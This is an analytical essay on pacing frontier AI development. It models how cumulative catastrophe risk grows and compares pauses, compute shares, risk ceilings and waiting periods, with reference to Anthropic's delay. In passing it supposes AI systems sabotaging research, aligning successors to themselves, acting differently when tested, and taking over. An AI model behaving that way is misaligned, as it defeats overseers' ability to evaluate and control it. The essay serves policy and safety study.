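Companies are still training and releasing stronger models, and no government has adopted the kind of ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If the draws continue, the total risk depends on how many models developers build, how dangerous each one is and how long each stays in use, all of which developers can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the people who build and govern AI can make the risk larger or smaller, so he rejects the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

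Suppose developers build ten models and people use each one for a year. Training a model adds 0.01 to the total hazard, and each month of use adds another 0.001. The total hazard is then 0.22, so the cumulative risk is about 20 per cent. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Change | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Each new model is half as dangerous to train | 16% |
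| Each model stays in use for six months instead of twelve | 15% |
| Developers build five models instead of ten | 10% |
| Each model is a fifth less dangerous than the last, in training and in use | 9% |

Building fewer models helps less if people keep using the old ones. With five models that each stay in use for two years, the risk is about 16 per cent instead of 10. The jumps in ability between models might also be larger with five models than with ten, which could make each jump more dangerous.

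A company can shorten its exposure to a bad model by withdrawing it quickly, but only if the company notices the problem before the harm is irreversible. Developers also need some way to end the dangerous period, such as a reliable way to align AI or defences strong enough to stop a misaligned one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) sorts what developers need into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Without evaluation, nobody knows when restraint is necessary or when it can end, though evaluation itself doesn't make any model safer.

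### Four ways to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, responded with four options that the United States could adopt alone.

The first is a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none to train new ones. The project describes this as a stopgap, partly because researchers could still find more efficient ways to run models and companies could prepare training data for later.

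Under the second option, companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to safety research. They would also have to publish the safety research, because inspectors would struggle to tell it from work that makes models more capable. A company that presented capability work as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors.

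The third option restricts which models companies can use to automate AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. It would have the largest effect when AI was improving fastest. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

The last option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period, and the government would require that risk to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent existential risk per month. In August the project considered this the best system in principle, though difficult to run well. A company could keep improving its models if it had good evidence that they were safe, or switch to a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much computing power. A limit on computing power would give it less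 reason to do either.

### What 1 per cent a month adds up to

If one company runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months, the chance that it causes one is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 per cent. If three companies each run that risk independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. If a shared cause always made all three fail together, the total would stay at about 17 per cent.

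The AI Futures Project derived its figure of 1 per cent from an example and did not claim that this level of risk was safe. In the example, the fastest possible development carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The project guessed that good regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three companies, that risk works out at roughly 1 per cent per company per month. This is an average, and the project expects that the maximum for any one month would have to be higher.

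A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk if development takes longer. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies at 1 per cent a month would reach a total risk of about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57 per cent a month. If six companies instead of three worked for 18 months, the total would rise to about 66 per cent even if every company obeyed the rule.

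A government that wanted to limit the total risk could set a risk budget for the whole period and divide it among the companies. With a budget of 5 per cent, three companies over 30 months could each run a risk of about 0.06 per cent a month. They could save some of their share for the most dangerous steps. A new competitor would need a share of the same budget. A company that had used up its share would have to stop training and also withdraw its existing models, or make them so safe that the remaining risk was negligible, because they would otherwise continue to add risk.

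Other industries limit risk per unit of activity. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1 per cent risk spread evenly over a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the FAA's limit. For nuclear power, American regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. If 400 reactors each just met that benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 80 per cent.

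A limit per hour or per reactor can still work for these industries because society survives an accident and can learn from it. Society couldn't do the same after permanently losing control of AI, so the chance of even one failure over the whole period matters much more.

### Rules that judge one model at a time

Current law mostly addresses risk one model at a time. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to assessing the systemic risks of each of their most advanced models and deciding whether those risks are acceptable before release. They write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state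 regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The Californian summaries come closer to recording risk over time, but neither set of rules caps the combined risk from all of one company's models or from all companies. Suppose regulators approved only models with less than a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If five companies each released ten models just under that limit, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 22 per cent. A company could also split one large upgrade into several small ones that each passed.

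Amodei proposes that American law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. These rules would cover draws that a test at public release misses, but each draw would still be judged separately.

### Can safety research keep risk under a ceiling?

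In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to keep its country from falling too far behind a rival. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Companies' computing power doubles every six months, and they divide it among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research.

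The hazard rate each month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard. Each addition of about 0.69 to the stock halves the hazard. In the basic version of the model, knowledge gained from today's AI protects people just as well from later, stronger AI.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent risk at full speed and assumes that the danger grows steeply with AI's ability. Under these assumptions, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. The combined hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, even with the safety research that companies do at full speed. A rate of 1.20 for one month would give about a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

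The ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or about 0.016 for each company. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take 17.2 months.

They have 30 months, because Gan assumes they can reach each level of ability up to 12 months late without being overtaken. That is enough time for the 17.2 months of work they need if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but nobody knows how productive it is. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, the work takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

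A policy also has to leave some computing power for developing the stronger models. Gan proposes that companies stop developing them for a year and use all their computing power for safety research. By the end of the year they have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. If it is exactly 0.69 times as productive, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. If it is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2 per cent.

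Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that the companies' services would lose 13 per cent of their value over five years, because they resume at full strength afterwards. Companies that depend on revenue and new investment would probably need government support to survive those 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a less demanding version would need only 7.5 months of full-time safety work. It would reduce the five-year value of services by 4.1 per cent and leave an 8 per cent risk, but customers would still lose about half the value of their services over the first two years.

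The risk of catastrophe under Gan's policy is only 8 per cent because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. Companies that ran a hazard of 0.0492 in each of the 30 months would also obey the ceiling, but they would create a 77 per cent risk. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control total risk directly, though companies would still need enough time to do the safety research.

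### Where the productivity figure comes from

Gan presents these percentages as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements and several assumptions in his own model. They do not measure the danger of real AI systems. The most important assumption is that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan calculates this figure, which nobody has observed, from the project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start.

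If safety research were half as productive, companies would need 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling, and if it were a quarter as productive, they would need 52. The results also depend on whether safety methods work on stronger models. If half the safety knowledge became useless as models improved, even the policy of a year of safety work followed by further safety research would need higher productivity than Gan assumes. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since some corrections to models carried over to new situations and others did not.

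The 75 per cent figure is also at the high end. Gan cites a forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25 per cent risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 of the assumed value. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore find the same ceiling much easier to meet.

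The model is most useful for showing which facts matter. A regulator considering a ceiling would need to know how quickly safety research reduces risk, and nobody currently has a good way to measure that.

### When should developers pause?

In Gan's model, pausing for a month at the start while ordinary safety research continues prevents about 0.12 of total hazard, and the models already in use add only about 0.002 during that month. By month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good, because the models in use are already dangerous and there is little later hazard left to prevent.

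One reason to wait before pausing, which Bostrom gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples over the period. With that change alone, the best time for a 12-month pause is still right at the start. But if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately.

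Waiting to pause gains little even under assumptions that favour it, and developers might miss the right moment. During very rapid progress, they would have to recognise the point where safety research was most valuable but the models were not yet too dangerous. An early pause leaves more room for error in timing.

Developers could also adjust their speed as they learn. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who study a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways that learning might happen. An AI regulator could require longer gaps between models after worrying test results and allow shorter ones after reassuring results. This would depend on the tests being reliable, which is doubtful if models behave differently when they detect that they are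 being tested.

A pause can also backfire if companies accumulate computing power while they wait and then use it to advance very quickly. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of pausing. In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can reduce risk, because people spend less time with each dangerous AI system. But this assumes the step hazard per month rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the rapid progress could cancel the benefit of the pause.

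Gan compares the different pacing rules in ten versions of the model, each with different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Only older models may do AI research | Between 36 points lower and 12 points higher |
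| Monthly risk ceiling | Between 74 points lower and 24 points higher |

A risk ceiling can increase the total risk because it slows companies down only when their models are already dangerous. People then spend longer with those models, and if safety research isn't productive enough at that stage, the extra exposure adds more risk than the research removes. The AI Futures Project argued in August for slowing down late because more capable AI would help with alignment. Whether a ceiling is the best rule or the worst therefore depends partly on how much such AI would help.

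Slowing down can be harmful if researchers learn nothing from it. When safety research has no effect in the model, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points.

### Why one company's caution isn't enough

Companies can reduce risk without slowing down by moving computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this would cut the risk from 75 to 51 per cent if customers gave up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months. If the risk started at 25 per cent, it would fall to 14 per cent. Companies should devote the most computing power to safety research, relative to customer services, early on, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. The remaining risk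 is still high, but competition makes it hard for any company to go further.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for commercial leadership. Each gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but bears only part of the danger it creates for everyone. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they all had to follow a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

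If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6 per cent. Six leading AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects it not to slow the race.

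These results assume strong competition. Gan sets its strength to make the companies in the model choose the 18-month pace, so the model can't establish that competition makes real companies go that fast. It does explain why a company might prefer a rule that binds every company over a promise that binds only itself.

In the model, if every company immediately shared everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

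### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

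Anthropic is delaying a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

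Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's researchers keep developing better methods during the six weeks.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei suggests the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, which limits the effect of the delay.

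| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

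The last two estimates are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model. All the waiting-period figures are based on the assumption that the rule stays in force while AI research becomes automated.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If every month of ordinary safety research removed 8.3 per cent of later hazard, as in Gan's scenario, two or three extra days would remove less than 1 per cent, and 37 extra days would remove about 10 per cent.

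Häggström is right that these measures gain little time, but they could also reduce risk in other ways. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it lowers the risk for every month that the next model exists. If it finds a flaw in its alignment training, it may avoid one bad draw. A 14-day wait also gives researchers a chance to examine a model before it helps build its successor. The value of the measures depends on how Anthropic uses the time, which nobody outside the company can yet judge.

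### Can anyone measure a 1 per cent risk?

A risk ceiling works only if someone can tell whether a company is below it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that aviation regulators base their limits on empirical data, and says such limits are difficult to apply to AI because its risks are hard to estimate reliably. The forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in avoiding strict limits, but independent experts see a similar problem. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, describes the right thresholds as unclear. It also found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

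Experience would take too long to show that the risk is low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent per company per month, regulators would need about 300 company-months of operation without a catastrophe. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate that record, even if their models stayed the same. Assessors would therefore have to rely on tests, smaller failures and their own judgement. If they estimated the monthly risk at 1 per cent when it was really 5, three companies could obey the ceiling for 18 months and create a 94 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 42 per cent.

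By late November, members of the AI Futures Project had come to oppose using such assessments to set the pace of AI development for now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would face strong pressure to let companies continue and might simply approve dangerous models. Westover also objects to waiting until a dangerous model is close before slowing down, because slowing down may take longer than expected.

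Westover prefers limits that inspectors can check more easily, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research or a six-month wait before new models can take part in it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid automation of AI research by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more lasting system.

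A cap on computing power makes the delay more predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling on monthly risk would limit that risk if assessors could enforce it accurately, though the length of the delay would be uncertain. For now the cap seems the better choice, because auditors can check how a company uses its chips far more reliably than they can distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one.

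Risk assessments can be useful even when their exact numbers are unreliable. Without knowing the absolute risk, assessors may be able to tell that one way of running a model is safer than another, or that a company has ignored an obvious warning. Lifland expects disputes over any government decision to block a model, but thinks governments should have that power because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own activities. A government that caps computing power will also need to estimate how dangerous the next models would be when it decides whether to lift the cap.
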